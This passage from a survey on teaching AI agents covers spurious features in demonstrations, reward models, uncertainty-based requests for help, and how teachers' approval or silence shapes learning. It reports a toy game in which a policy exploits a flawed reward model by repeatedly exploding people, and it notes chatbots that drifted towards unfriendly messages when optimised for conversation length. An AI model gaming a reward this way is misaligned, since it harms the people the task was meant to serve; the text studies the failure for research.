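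The result for the third object is still interesting, because the new demonstrations contained no mistakes and nothing new about the original two objects. They did not rule out the shortcut, since a policy that followed the camera except when the instruction named the third object would have fitted every demonstration. Fine-tuning evidently did not produce that more complicated rule, so the learner's bias helped the teacher in this case.

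More varied demonstrations can also make generalisation worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA, a smaller policy, then went from some success on new pairings of task and viewpoint to none, because each new camera angle identified a single task.

A shortcut already in the data can be hard to find by looking at the failures. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot has to pull a target book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lies on top of it and vertically if another book does. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to go with the horizontal pull. The background was also white in the tests, and the robot often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded 44% of the time. CUPID estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the policy's failures, and it identified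 horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the data accordingly, success rose to 84%.

A more obvious approach is to train a classifier to tell failed attempts from successful ones and see which features it uses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a method of this kind, Demo-SCORE, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, the one thing the robot should have based its actions on. The background was white in every test, so the classifier could not have used it to tell failures from successes.

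### A reward model that learned the score bar

Some agents learn what the expert is trying to achieve instead of copying the expert's actions. They use a *reward model*, a network that scores situations by how good they are, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to reach situations with high scores. A spurious feature can do more damage in these agents than in ones that copy actions, because the policy will learn to reach situations that contain it.

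Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, mentions a well-known image classifier whose training images showed wolves only on snow, and which labelled any picture with a light background as a wolf. The same research programme has produced a toy video game, *Humans*, in which a reward model makes this sort of mistake and an agent acts on it.

In the game, people fleeing danger enter from the left of the screen, and the player has to get them off the right before they die. Obstacles block the way. Pressing "d" makes the person in front drill through the next obstacle. Pressing "e" makes that person explode, which kills them and anyone nearby but clears some obstacles. A yellow bar at the top of the screen grows with each rescue. After an explosion, a large yellow frowning face appears, to let human players know they have done something wrong.

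A human played several rounds well, with every rescue labelled as an increase in reward. The reward model learned from the ten frames before each rescue and the ten after it, and was almost perfectly accurate on held-out examples. But it had mostly learned to recognise a yellow bar getting longer, which always happened when a person left the screen in the training data and was simpler to recognise.

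This caused no trouble until the policy began to maximise the learned reward. The frowning face, which the designer had added as a warning to human players, covers the score bar in yellow, and the reward model scored it far higher than a real rescue. The policy soon learned to press "e" repeatedly and blow everybody up.

The agent then tried to correct itself without a teacher. It gathered the frames that the learned reward rated highly during its own play and compared them with the rewarded frames from the human's rounds. A classifier separated the two groups in its first pass through the data. The classifier took longer to tell the game's first ten levels from the next ten, which gave the agent a rough standard for how different two sets of frames normally look. This quick separation suggested that the learned reward might be wrong but did not prove it, since an agent can also find a good,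 unfamiliar way to play.

The agent then trained a second reward model on the original data, with its own suspicious frames added as negative examples. It could instead have shown both sets of frames to a human and asked whether they were equally good. A policy trained on the corrected reward pressed "d" constantly, which in this game is nearly as good as playing carefully. The frames that the second reward model rated highly were also hard to tell apart from the human's.

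The agent still had two reward models, with no proof of which was right. When it was trained on the lower of their two values, it did about as well as with the corrected reward alone and saved almost everyone. Averaging the two was less reliable, since equal weights gave unstable results and giving the original reward more weight gave very bad ones.

### Correcting the behaviour without correcting the concept

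The corrected agent rescues people, but that doesn't show that its reward model recognises rescues. A reader who reran the code tested whether it does, using two kinds of doctored frame. In one kind the bar grows but nobody escapes, and in the other somebody escapes but the bar doesn't change. A model that had learned to recognise rescues would give the first kind a low score and the second a high one.

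The negative examples barely changed either score. The score for the bar growing on its own rose slightly, from 0.578 to 0.597, when it should have fallen, and the score for a rescue with a frozen bar stayed near zero. This held for every number of negative examples tried, up to the 720 used originally. The corrected model still depended on the bar and had learned only that explosions and frowning faces don't count.

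The reason is that the negative examples were frames from the agent's own play, and in the real game the bar always moves when somebody escapes. No amount of play will produce a frame in which one happens without the other. The rule "the bar grows and there is no frowning face" fits all the human's examples and all the negative ones. It also leads to good play, so the agent's behaviour gives no reason to doubt it.

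The reader then tried *counterfactual* positive examples, which show something the game would never produce. They took frames of real rescues, redrew them with the bar frozen, and labelled them as rewarding. As few as 40 of these examples raised the score above zero for a rescue without the bar. They also cut the score for the bar without a rescue from 0.516 to 0.191 on levels that the model had not trained on, even though no frame showing the bar without a rescue had been labelled negative.

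The first change is expected, since a model that requires a growing bar can no longer fit the data. The second was not necessary, because a model that rewarded either a growing bar or an escape would have fitted all the examples. Presumably, once the model had to recognise escapes, the bar helped less in fitting them, so the model came to rely on it less. The remaining 0.191 suggests that the model still used the bar somewhat.

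The redrawn frames corrected the concept because they separated the rescue from the bar, not because they were positive examples. A frame with a growing bar and no rescue, marked negative, would also separate the two, but the agent would not come across either kind of frame by playing. The third object in the robot experiment had a similar effect, because it was the first the arm had seen from both cameras.

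This is one person's test on a very simple game, so it cannot show how often larger systems are left with the wrong concept after a correction. It does show that a system can behave well in the original environment and still have the wrong concept. The repair also relied on a human who already knew that the score bar was causing the problem and could redraw the picture without it. With wolves on snow, the feature to vary is obvious once someone has pointed it out. Armstrong notes that a modern image model might well get the wolves right simply by having seen enough wolves and dogs, but regards this as adding the hard cases to the training data rather than learning to generalise beyond it.

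## How an agent can tell that a situation is new or doubtful

An agent with a doubtful rule does less harm if it asks for help before acting on it. To know when to ask, it must be able to detect, without the teacher, that the rule may not hold in the current situation. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, describe two kinds of situation in which an agent should ask. An *unfamiliar* situation is very different from anything the expert has demonstrated. An *ambiguous* situation is close to demonstrations of different actions, and the agent cannot tell which to follow.

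Suppose a dishwasher-loading robot has only seen plates and cups. A cast-iron pan is unfamiliar to it, and one demonstration with the pan would teach it something new. Now suppose the expert put some knives in the machine and washed others by hand, and the robot's camera can't detect the difference between the two kinds. The next knife is ambiguous, and another demonstration may not help, because the robot still can't see which kind it is.

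Ambiguity also arises when two actions are equally good. Chernova and Veloso give the example of an obstacle that a robot can pass on either side. People choose a side arbitrarily, so the robot's confidence stays low and it keeps asking which side to take. They later extended their method to store such choices explicitly.

### Confident Execution

Chernova and Veloso's method, Confident Execution, tests for unfamiliar and ambiguous situations separately. The policy is a classifier, which assigns each situation to one of a fixed set of actions and reports how confident it is. The agent acts by itself only if the situation passes two checks:

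- The distance to the most similar demonstration is below a threshold.
- The classifier's confidence is above a threshold.

If a situation does not pass the thresholds, the agent pauses and asks the teacher what to do. The answer becomes a new training example, and the agent retrains its classifier and recalculates both thresholds. At the start no situation can pass, so the teacher makes every decision. As demonstrations accumulate, the agent asks less often.

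The distance threshold is three times the average distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbour in the dataset. If that average is 1 unit, the agent may act up to 3 units from the nearest demonstration.

To set its confidence thresholds, the agent holds back some demonstrations, predicts the actions in them and collects its mistakes. Each decision boundary, the edge of a region that the classifier assigns to one action, has its own threshold, which is the average confidence of the mistakes at that boundary. Suppose the classifier wrongly chose "turn left" three times, with confidences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. The average is 0.65, so the agent will turn left by itself only when its confidence is higher than that.

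Earlier systems used a single threshold set by hand, so agents asked too much about some actions and too little about others. Separate thresholds reduce this problem, but averaging lets some mistakes through, such as the one at 0.80 in the example. Chernova and Veloso chose the average so that a few noisy examples would not dominate, and they suggest using the maximum instead for a more cautious agent. If the classifier made no mistakes at a boundary, the threshold there is zero, so low confidence never makes the agent ask.

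### Why confidence needs a distance check

A classifier's confidence can be highest where it has no examples. Chernova and Veloso illustrate this with demonstrations that form a ring around an empty centre. For instance, a gardener might steer a robot mower around a circular pond, recording "keep mowing" at 60 positions, each 10 metres from the middle. Some classifiers represent the examples of an action as a bell-shaped cloud centred on their average position. Such a classifier would be most confident in "keep mowing" at the middle of the pond, because that is the average of the recorded positions.

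The distance check catches this error. Neighbouring positions on the ring are about 1 metre apart, so the threshold is about 3 metres, and the middle of the pond is 10 metres from every demonstration.

The check can fail when there are fewer demonstrations. If the gardener had recorded only 12 positions, they would be about 5.2 metres apart and the threshold would be 15.5 metres, so the middle of the pond would count as familiar. The threshold rises as the demonstrations become sparser, which makes the check less strict when the agent has seen less of the space.

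The fraction problems from the earlier feature table show the same weakness. The two multiplication problems, 4/5 × 8/3 and 5/7 × 3/7, differ in four of the ten yes-or-no features, so they are √4 = 2 units apart and the threshold is 6. But two situations with ten such features can be at most √10, or about 3.2, units apart, so nothing would count as unfamiliar. The addition problem 1/9 + 1/3 is 1.4 units from 5/7 × 3/7, closer than the two multiplication problems are to each other. The confidence check would not help either, because a classifier trained on only one action has no other action to predict, so the agent would multiply 1/9 by 1/3 without asking.

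This test is harsher than the one Chernova and Veloso had in mind, since they worked with sensor readings and hundreds of demonstrations. But part of the problem would remain with more data, because the distance counts every feature equally. It gives a change of sign no more weight than a change in whether a numerator is even.

### STAND: asking whether the possible rules agree

AI2T learns preconditions with STAND, an algorithm by Weitekamp and colleagues (last revised in February 2026). STAND keeps many classifiers that fit the examples and measures how far they agree, instead of relying on the confidence of one.

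An ordinary decision-tree program finds the test that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones and splits the examples by that test. It repeats this within each group until every group is all positive or all negative. With few examples, several tests often tie for best, and the program picks one at random. STAND keeps every test that scores within 10% of the best. This tolerance shrinks as a group gains examples and reaches zero at 50 examples.

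Keeping so many options could produce an unmanageable number of trees. But different tests often select the same examples, and STAND stores each group of examples only once. It can therefore learn the whole collection in slightly more time than it takes to learn one tree.

STAND also records everything that the examples in each final group have in common, which Weitekamp and colleagues call the group's *specific extension*. The trees correspond to the most general boundary in Mitchell's version space, and the extensions to the most specific. The match is only approximate because STAND considers only the rules that its step-by-step tree-building could reach, which may not include the right one.

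To score a new situation, STAND multiplies two numbers:

**certainty = specific match × agreement**

The specific match measures how much of the groups' specific extensions the new situation shares. Agreement measures what proportion of the tests leading into those groups the situation satisfies. The match is lower when the situation is unlike the past examples, and agreement is lower when the trees sort it differently.

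### A worked case

Suppose STAND has three labelled examples of the rule "multiply the numerators", and the agent is deciding whether to apply it to 2/9 + 5/9.

| Feature | 4/5 × 8/3 (right) | 2/7 × 3/7 (right) | 1/9 + 1/3 (wrong) | 2/9 + 5/9 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign is × | yes | yes | no | no |
| The left numerator is even | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The denominators are equal | no | yes | no | yes |
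| The left denominator is odd | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The right fraction is less than 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Two tests each separate the examples perfectly: whether the sign is × and whether the left numerator is even. An ordinary decision tree would pick one of them at random. If it picked the numerator test, it would multiply the fractions in 2/9 + 5/9 without flagging the case as doubtful.

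STAND keeps both tests. The new problem's even numerator puts it in the positive group, but its plus sign puts it in the negative group. The two positive examples have three features in common, and the new problem has two of them, a match of 2/3. The negative group does not support multiplying, so it contributes 0, and the average for the two groups is 1/3. Four test results lead into the two groups (× or an even numerator for the positive one, + or an odd numerator for the negative one), and the problem satisfies two of them, so agreement is 1/2. The certainty that multiplying is right is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%.

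The certainty that multiplying is *wrong* is 15%, since the problem shares three of the negative example's five feature values. The two scores do not add up to 100%, because in STAND a lower certainty for one answer does not raise the certainty for the other. The problem 4/9 × 2/5 passes both tests and has all three shared features, so the certainty that multiplying is right there is 100%.

If the teacher now marks multiplication wrong for 2/9 + 5/9, the even numerator no longer separates the examples, and the sign alone is the best test. Low certainty thus helps the teacher find a useful example.

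This calculation weights everything equally, whereas the real algorithm gives less weight to groups with few examples. Its best version also uses *hierarchical shrinkage*, which pulls the statistics of small groups towards those of the larger groups they came from, because coincidences are common in small groups.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Weitekamp and colleagues tested STAND on artificial data designed to be difficult. Each precondition joined two short lists of conditions with an "or", and STAND had to find it among 400 features, many of which tended to occur together. Of the 100 training examples, only 20 were negative, and most of these came early, as they would if a learner were improving.

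After all 100 examples, STAND with shrinkage classified 92.8% of unseen cases correctly, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary decision tree and 56.7% for neural networks. XGBoost, a popular method that builds trees one after another to correct the errors of earlier ones, reached 84.8%. When STAND rated an action as certain to be right, it was right 99.71% of the time.

STAND's advantage depends on the kind of data. On six standard datasets with more examples and more noise, STAND averaged 86% to 87%, slightly below XGBoost's 89%. STAND is meant for small, consistent sets of examples, but a careless teacher's examples are noisy too.

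STAND's certainty scores had more mixed results in the simulations that Weitekamp and colleagues ran for AI2T in 2024, before STAND's latest revision. An automated teacher trained agents on 100 problems each in fraction arithmetic and column addition. One measure was how often the certainty score changed in the right direction, rising for correct actions and falling for incorrect ones. STAND did considerably better on this measure overall than XGBoost, which was little better than chance. In column addition, however, STAND's scores moved in the wrong direction more often than not during the first 60 problems.

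Weitekamp and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rules for addition need an "or", so STAND was still finding new alternatives and its set of possible rules was growing. Sixty problems is a lot for a teacher. In the later AI2T user study, people stopped after 9 to 14 addition problems, although their agents also learned the order of steps, which should have made the preconditions easier to learn.

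The other measure was precision, the percentage of actions rated above a given certainty that were actually correct.

| Subject and certainty | STAND | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 90% or more | 93.19 | 98.35 | 97.15 |
| Addition, 100% | 99.81 | 100 | 94.79 |
| Fractions, 90% or more | 95.70 | 99.39 | 95.19 |
| Fractions, 100% | 100 | 100 | 93.72 |

(A random forest combines many trees, each trained on a random sample of the examples.) XGBoost was at least as precise as STAND in every row. Weitekamp and colleagues argue that actions scored between 90% and 100% *should* sometimes be wrong, so STAND's 93% precision matches its scores better than XGBoost's 98%. This is a fair point about calibration, but a teacher deciding which actions to leave unchecked would prefer the higher precision, provided that enough actions score that high. On the artificial data, XGBoost's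 high scores were much less reliable, so neither method is clearly better for this purpose.

STAND learned better rules than decision trees did. After 20 problems, it reached 98.7% in fractions and 85% in addition, compared with 88% and 76% for the decision trees. The larger improvement in addition came from a separate component that learned the order of steps, which raised the figure from 85% to 99.7%. After 100 problems, all 40 simulated agents with that component were perfect at addition, compared with 19 of 40 using STAND alone.

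### Robots that ask for help

Neural robot policies have no list of candidate rules, so researchers have looked for other signs of doubt. A common one is disagreement among several copies of a policy trained on the same demonstrations. The robot asks for help when the copies' proposed actions differ by more than a fixed amount.

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show disagreement failing in two ways in a driving simulator. When a car ahead suddenly turned right, disagreement stayed below the threshold, so it gave no warning of the safety violation that followed. Later in training, it triggered a request for help on a curve that the agent could already handle. Cai and colleagues also say that measures like Chernova and Veloso's distance work poorly when observations contain many numbers.

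An alternative, AIM, learns when to ask from the expert's own interventions. The expert watches the first two runs and takes over when the agent goes wrong. A network then learns to give high scores to actions that depart from the expert's, and to the moments leading up to them. The agent asks for help when its score is higher than 95% of the scores for situations it has handled alone. With 2,000 steps of expert help, AIM agents completed 82% of unseen test drives, close to the expert's own 84%, while agents that relied on disagreement completed 58% to 60%. The "experts" were trained networks, so the result does not show how AIM would perform with an inconsistent human.

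In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to predict when a robot needed help, using four measures of uncertainty for each token produced by the robot's policy, π₀-FAST. This policy generates movements as a string of tokens, much as a language model generates text. When a person had labelled every step of the training runs, the network caught 78% of the steps where the robot needed help, and 80% of its requests for help were justified. When the labels covered only whether each run had succeeded, it caught 19%. A simple cut-off on one measure caught 82%, but about two thirds of its requests were unnecessary.

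*INSIGHT* needed step-by-step labels to work well, and these take a lot of work to produce. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a detector that trains only on successful runs. This avoids the labelling but gives the detector no examples of failure.

A robot may also be unsure what the user wants. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, separate this from being unable to do the task, because a person can resolve the first by answering a question, which takes much less effort than taking over the controls. Their robot samples ten action sequences and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then judges which outcomes fit the instruction, and it can also choose "none of the above".

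The model's judgements were overconfident. Suppose the user asks for a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sequences put it in the right-hand hole. The model would strongly favour that hole, even though the user might be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues first had the model list what the user might mean, which reduced the overconfidence. They then used *conformal prediction*, a method that sets a cut-off from cases with known answers. They collected 80 such cases and chose a cut-off that kept every correct option in at least 69 of them. In new cases of the same kind, this cut-off should keep every correct option at least 85% of the time.

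What the robot does depends on which options pass the cut-off:

- If a single action passes, the robot performs it.
- If several options pass, it asks the user what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take over.

When the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, human input took up 6% of the steps, counting each question as one step. It took up 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked on the basis of disagreement. The 85% guarantee applies only if new situations come from the same distribution as the 80 cases, so it does not cover truly unfamiliar situations, where the robot may need it most. Karli and colleagues point out the same limitation, and their detectors also did worse when objects moved or new ones appeared.

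Frequent requests for help burden supervisors even when the robot has a reason to ask. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise an exploring robot while also checking pictures of objects it had found. One version of the robot asked for help whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10. The other had used simulated missions to learn when human help was likely to lead to progress. This second version asked for help 10.7 times per session instead of 17.0 and explored 678 square metres instead of 596, and its supervisors reported a lower workload.

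This was a navigation task with no demonstrated rule to over-generalise, and a robot can easily measure that it is stuck. Chernova and Thomaz's household robot would get no such signal when it loaded the red-handled knife, because the loading would go smoothly.

### Confident mistakes

An agent's certainty comes from the same examples and features as its rule, so an error in them can affect both. In the worked case, STAND reported less than 100% certainty in multiplying for 2/9 + 5/9 because one of its tests used the sign. If the sign were missing from its features, the only perfect test left would be whether the left numerator is even. The new problem passes that test and shares everything the positive examples still have in common, so STAND would report 100% certainty in the wrong action.

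Wrong actions also get high scores in practice. AI2T gave its mistaken multiplication for 1/9 + 1/3 a certainty of only 49%. But an illustration of its interface shows the agent proposing two further actions, both wrong and each with a certainty of 97%, just after a teacher has demonstrated steps for 4/5 × 8/3.

Chernova and Veloso found that their agents still made mistakes with high confidence, and they say such mistakes typically result from over-generalisation. In their driving simulator, agents trained only through their own requests for help still occasionally hit other cars after they had stopped asking. More requests would not have prevented these collisions, because the agents were confident in the actions that caused them. Chernova and Veloso therefore paired Confident Execution with a teacher who watches the agent and can correct actions it takes without asking.

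## Confirmation and what a teacher's approval or silence tells the agent

As an agent improves, its teacher finds less to correct, so approval comes to make up most of the feedback. Giving approval takes little effort; in AI2T it takes a single click. Approval helps the agent apply a rule in more of the situations where it holds, but does very little to stop the agent from applying the rule elsewhere.

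### What a "yes" changes

After demonstrations of 4/5 × 8/3 and 5/7 × 3/7, the agent had 64 possible rules for multiplying numerators. Suppose it now proposes multiplying in 1/2 × 3/4, and the teacher clicks "yes". Both denominators are even, whereas they were odd in both demonstrations, so "the denominator is odd" cannot be a condition for either fraction. That leaves four possible conditions and 2⁴ = 16 rules. The most specific rule now covers 64 of the 1,024 combinations of features, up from 16. The agent also rightly becomes more certain about multiplying in problems such as 3/8 × 1/6, where all 16 remaining rules apply, whereas only 16 of the 64 did before.

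However, half of the remaining rules still ignore the × sign, so the rules are still evenly split over 1/9 + 1/3. Before the "yes", 8 of 64 rules would have multiplied in 1/2 + 1/4, and now 8 of 16 would. The teacher's truthful answer about one problem has therefore made the agent more confident in a wrong action on another.

The agent uses a rule to propose an action only where the rule's precondition holds, so a teacher's "yes" can never contradict that rule. It can only eliminate narrower rules that don't cover the situation.

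An agent can therefore collect any number of confirmations while being right for the wrong reason. For example, the decision tree that learned to multiply whenever the left numerator is even multiplies in 4/9 × 2/5, and the teacher approves, as will happen in every multiplication problem that starts with an even numerator. The mistake shows only in problems such as 2/9 + 5/9, where the agent multiplies wrongly, and 3/5 × 2/7, where it proposes nothing. If the teacher demonstrates multiplication in 3/5 × 2/7, the agent gets another positive example, but one that the faulty rule would never have proposed, so it rules out the numerator test.

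### What an agent loses by ignoring "yes"

Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, measured the effect of confirmation by disabling it. Their motivating example is a robot that wipes tables and must press hard on marker but gently on almonds. In their simplified version, the agent sees a coloured shape and chooses the speed, energy and direction of its action. Hidden rules link colours and shapes to the required manner.

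A simulated teacher says "yes" if the action obeys the rules. Otherwise it gives a full correction, such as "no, when you see red squares do it gently and slowly", or a partial one, such as "no, do it quickly", which leaves out the feature that mattered. The agent starts without knowing any colour words or how much energy counts as gentle.

Appelgren and Lascarides ran two experiments, each with five runs of 100 situations. In one, the teacher gave only full corrections, and in the other, the teacher stated half of the rules only partially. They measured *regret*, the number of situations in which the teacher had to correct the agent.

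| Agent | What it learns from | Regret, full corrections | Regret, half partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | 16 | 31 |
| No Negative | Everything, except that corrections give it no negative examples of a manner | 10 | 22 |
| Just No | Only whether the teacher said yes or no | 10 | 16 |
| No Assent | Corrections, but not "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Full | Everything | 5 | 11 |

The agent made two more mistakes in each experiment when it ignored "yes". This difference is small compared with the standard deviations, which ranged from 2 to 6 for the last two agents, but it was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.003).

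The loss arises because the agent learns from the two kinds of feedback in combination. The agent learns from "No, do it gently" that its last action was not gentle, but it doesn't get an example of a gentle one. Suppose it later becomes fairly sure that an object is red and that red things require gentleness. If it then acts and hears "yes", the energy it used must count as gentle. The "yes" supplies a positive example that the corrections could not, but the agent needs the earlier corrections to interpret it.

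In this task, a "yes" could also be evidence against a rule that was too broad. If the agent acts slowly on a red shape and the teacher approves, "do red things quickly" becomes less likely, because no action is both slow and quick. But a fraction tutor often accepts any of several next steps, so its approval of one is not evidence against the others.

Negative examples helped the agent more than confirmation did. Without negative examples, the agent made 5 more mistakes in one experiment and 11 more in the other, and Appelgren and Lascarides could not fully explain why the effect was so large. Their teacher responded truthfully to every action, which human teachers do not do.

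### When the teacher keeps quiet

A teacher's silence can mean disapproval, approval or nothing. A dog trainer who rewards good behaviour with treats shows disapproval by withholding one, an examiner who marks only errors shows approval by leaving the page blank, and a teacher who has left the room shows neither. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model that separates these cases by how often a teacher stays silent after right and wrong actions.

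In the model, the teacher first judges the action and gets it wrong with probability ε. The teacher then stays silent with probability μ₊ if the action seemed right, and μ₋ if it seemed wrong. The overall chances of silence are:

- after a correct action, (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
- after an incorrect action, εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A teacher who misjudges 5% of actions, and who stays silent after 10% of those that seem right and 90% of those that seem wrong, will be silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of incorrect ones. Silence from this teacher therefore favours "wrong" by about 6 to 1, while explicit praise favours "right" by 19 to 1. If a teacher speaks up only to object, silence favours "right" instead. If silence is equally likely after actions that seem right and actions that seem wrong (μ₊ = μ₋), it carries no information and the agent should ignore it, whether the teacher comments on nearly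 everything or has stopped paying attention.

An agent rarely knows in advance how often a teacher stays silent after right and wrong actions. Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, I-SABL, estimates these rates during training from cases where explicit feedback has already made the right action fairly clear, and uses them to interpret silence elsewhere.

In a test of I-SABL, volunteers trained a virtual dog to chase away rats arriving from 12 points around the screen. I-SABL learned a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions, against 23% for a version that ignored silence. Many of the volunteers had experience with dogs and mostly gave rewards, so their silences were unusually informative. In a separate simulation, an agent mistook a teacher who praised correct actions for one who criticised mistakes. It failed to learn the task in most runs because it counted every silence after a mistake as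 approval.

I-SABL assumes that a teacher's habits stay the same throughout a session. Most teachers' habits did, but one volunteer described rewarding every success at first and only random ones later, so silence stopped meaning "wrong". A teacher whose attention drifts halfway through would cause the same problem. The dog also learned each of its 12 situations separately, so the study did not test how silence should change a rule that covers many situations.

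The fraction problem shows why that step is hard. At 1/9 + 1/3, a teacher clicks "yes" beside the conversion box and leaves "1 = 1 × 1" unmarked. If this teacher reliably approves correct steps, the silence is good evidence against multiplying and gives the rule the negative example it needs. But Weitekamp and colleagues report that users of an earlier system often approved the first correct proposal and moved on without grading the rest. Some of the skipped proposals may have been correct, and an agent that treated those as mistakes would make its rules too narrow.

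A teaching system could test whether a teacher's silence reflects agreement or inattention by occasionally proposing a step it knows to be wrong. *Bsmooth* (2016) describes a similar test of a system that clarifies ambiguous search terms by offering people a default meaning, which they might accept out of agreement or laziness. The researchers compared how often people accepted the default with how often others chose the same meaning when asked outright, then repeated the test with a bad default. The rates were similar both times, so laziness did not seem to explain much.

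Conversational systems face the same ambiguity when a user simply carries on. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model classifies the user's next message as positive or negative feedback. It is instructed to count moving on to the next stage as approval, but to lean towards negative when a message sounds neutral. Treating continued conversation as approval can backfire. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), chatbots optimised for signals such as a longer conversation tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, which suggests that people keep talking for reasons other than satisfaction.

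### People praise more than they blame

In her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) had 18 people teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative rewards of any size. On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still acting largely at random, so her improvement doesn't fully explain the bias. Thomaz suggests that people treated Sophie as a social being who needed encouragement.

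Players apparently used some of this praise to tell Sophie what to pick up next. The game let them attach a reward to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. A learning algorithm that treats every reward as feedback on the last action would instead credit whatever Sophie had just done.

Loftin and colleagues found a similar lean towards praise among their volunteers. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the teacher mostly rewarded correct actions and let mistakes pass, while in only 6 the teacher mostly punished mistakes and let correct actions pass. In another 93 the teacher usually responded to both, and in 3 the teacher rarely responded at all. The lean was weaker among paid online workers, who regularly gave both kinds of feedback in about 86% of sessions and mainly praise in 11%. Sessions with mainly punishment were rare in both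 groups.

If the agent ignores silence, a teacher who only praises gives it only positive examples, and these cannot narrow a rule that is too broad.

### Right, or only better than before

A teacher may also praise an agent for improving when its action is still wrong. For example, a household robot that has been leaving dirty knives on the floor might put the red-handled knife in the dishwasher, which will ruin it. Its owner, relieved that the knife isn't on the floor, says "good". If the robot stores this as a positive example, it will learn to put that knife in the dishwasher.

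MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge in this relative way. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, it took the same acceptable but slow route for every group, and participants rated its first step from −50 to 50. The median rating was positive after bad behaviour (24) but negative after acceptable (−23.5) or good (−18) behaviour.

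TAMER, an earlier and widely used method, does not allow for this. It treats each piece of feedback as an example of how much reward an action deserves in a given situation, learns to predict that reward, and chooses the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

**A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)**

Here Q(s, a) is how well things go if the agent takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is how well they go if it behaves as usual from the start. The action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action earns praise when the agent nearly always takes the worst one, because its advantage is then about 2 − 1 = 1, but it earns blame once the agent reliably takes the best one, because its advantage has fallen to about 2 − 3 = −1.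 The best action's advantage shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, so a teacher can reasonably stop praising it.

COACH changes the policy directly, by an amount proportional to the feedback. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed the difference with a robot they trained to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first gave it many rapid rewards for staying near the ball, then trained it to approach the cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed. They rewarded it once more for this, and under TAMER it moved forward. To see why, suppose it had been predicting a reward of 10 for staying and 4 for moving. A single reward of 1 lowers the first prediction, and if that falls below 4, the robot moves even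 though the teacher approved of its staying. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

The advantage is only a rough model of how people give feedback. If the dog always behaves acceptably, doing so again has an advantage of zero, yet participants who had seen only acceptable behaviour gave it clearly negative ratings, perhaps because they were impatient for progress. The robot trials also had only one trainer, who was one of the researchers. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH can end up with sub-optimal behaviour even when feedback follows the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges whether the teacher's feedback expresses advantage, reward or the desired policy.

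None of these methods determines whether a particular "good" belongs in a rule learner's list of positive examples. A designer can avoid the problem by asking the teacher a narrower question, such as whether a step is correct, instead of inviting general praise.

### Grading every proposal

In AI2T, the teacher answers that narrower question, "Is this action correct?", for every action the program proposes. A panel lists the proposals for the current step. After the last answer, the program prompts the teacher to demonstrate any correct actions that are missing.

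Weitekamp and colleagues tested two versions, each with ten people, most of them graduate students. The first version had no such panel, and some participants moved on without grading every proposal. It also displayed every order in which a pupil could carry out the four conversion steps, and some participants found grading them all tedious. Three of the ten produced a fully correct agent for a simplified form of addition. Eight went on to fractions, and two of them produced a fully correct agent for that task.

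The second version added the panel, grouped steps that could come in any order, and used an agent that learned the structure of the procedure. Its users consistently graded everything before moving on. Eight of ten trained a fully correct agent for addition, this time in its normal, harder form, and five of ten trained a fully correct fraction agent. Six of the ten had little or no programming experience, and the median training time was 22 minutes per subject.

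Weitekamp and colleagues did not assign people to versions at random, and they changed the agent and the interface together, so the studies cannot show how much the grading panel helped. Their simulations suggest that the better agent accounts for much of the gain. The researchers were also available to answer questions, and they warned participants who had begun to teach a procedure other than the intended one, which is help that a teacher working alone would not have had.

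### Deciding when to stop

All ten participants in the second study told the researchers when they thought their fraction agent was finished, and half of them were wrong. In a test on 100 new problems, two of these five agents behaved correctly in only about 40% of situations. Both participants had made teaching mistakes that they didn't find. Weitekamp and colleagues note that a wrongly graded action is harder to track down than a faulty demonstration, which produces a visibly bad skill. The other three agents fell short at between 89% and 99%, probably because the participants had used too few problems. The successful participants had worked through 14 to 21 fraction problems, compared with 9 to 16 for the unsuccessful ones.

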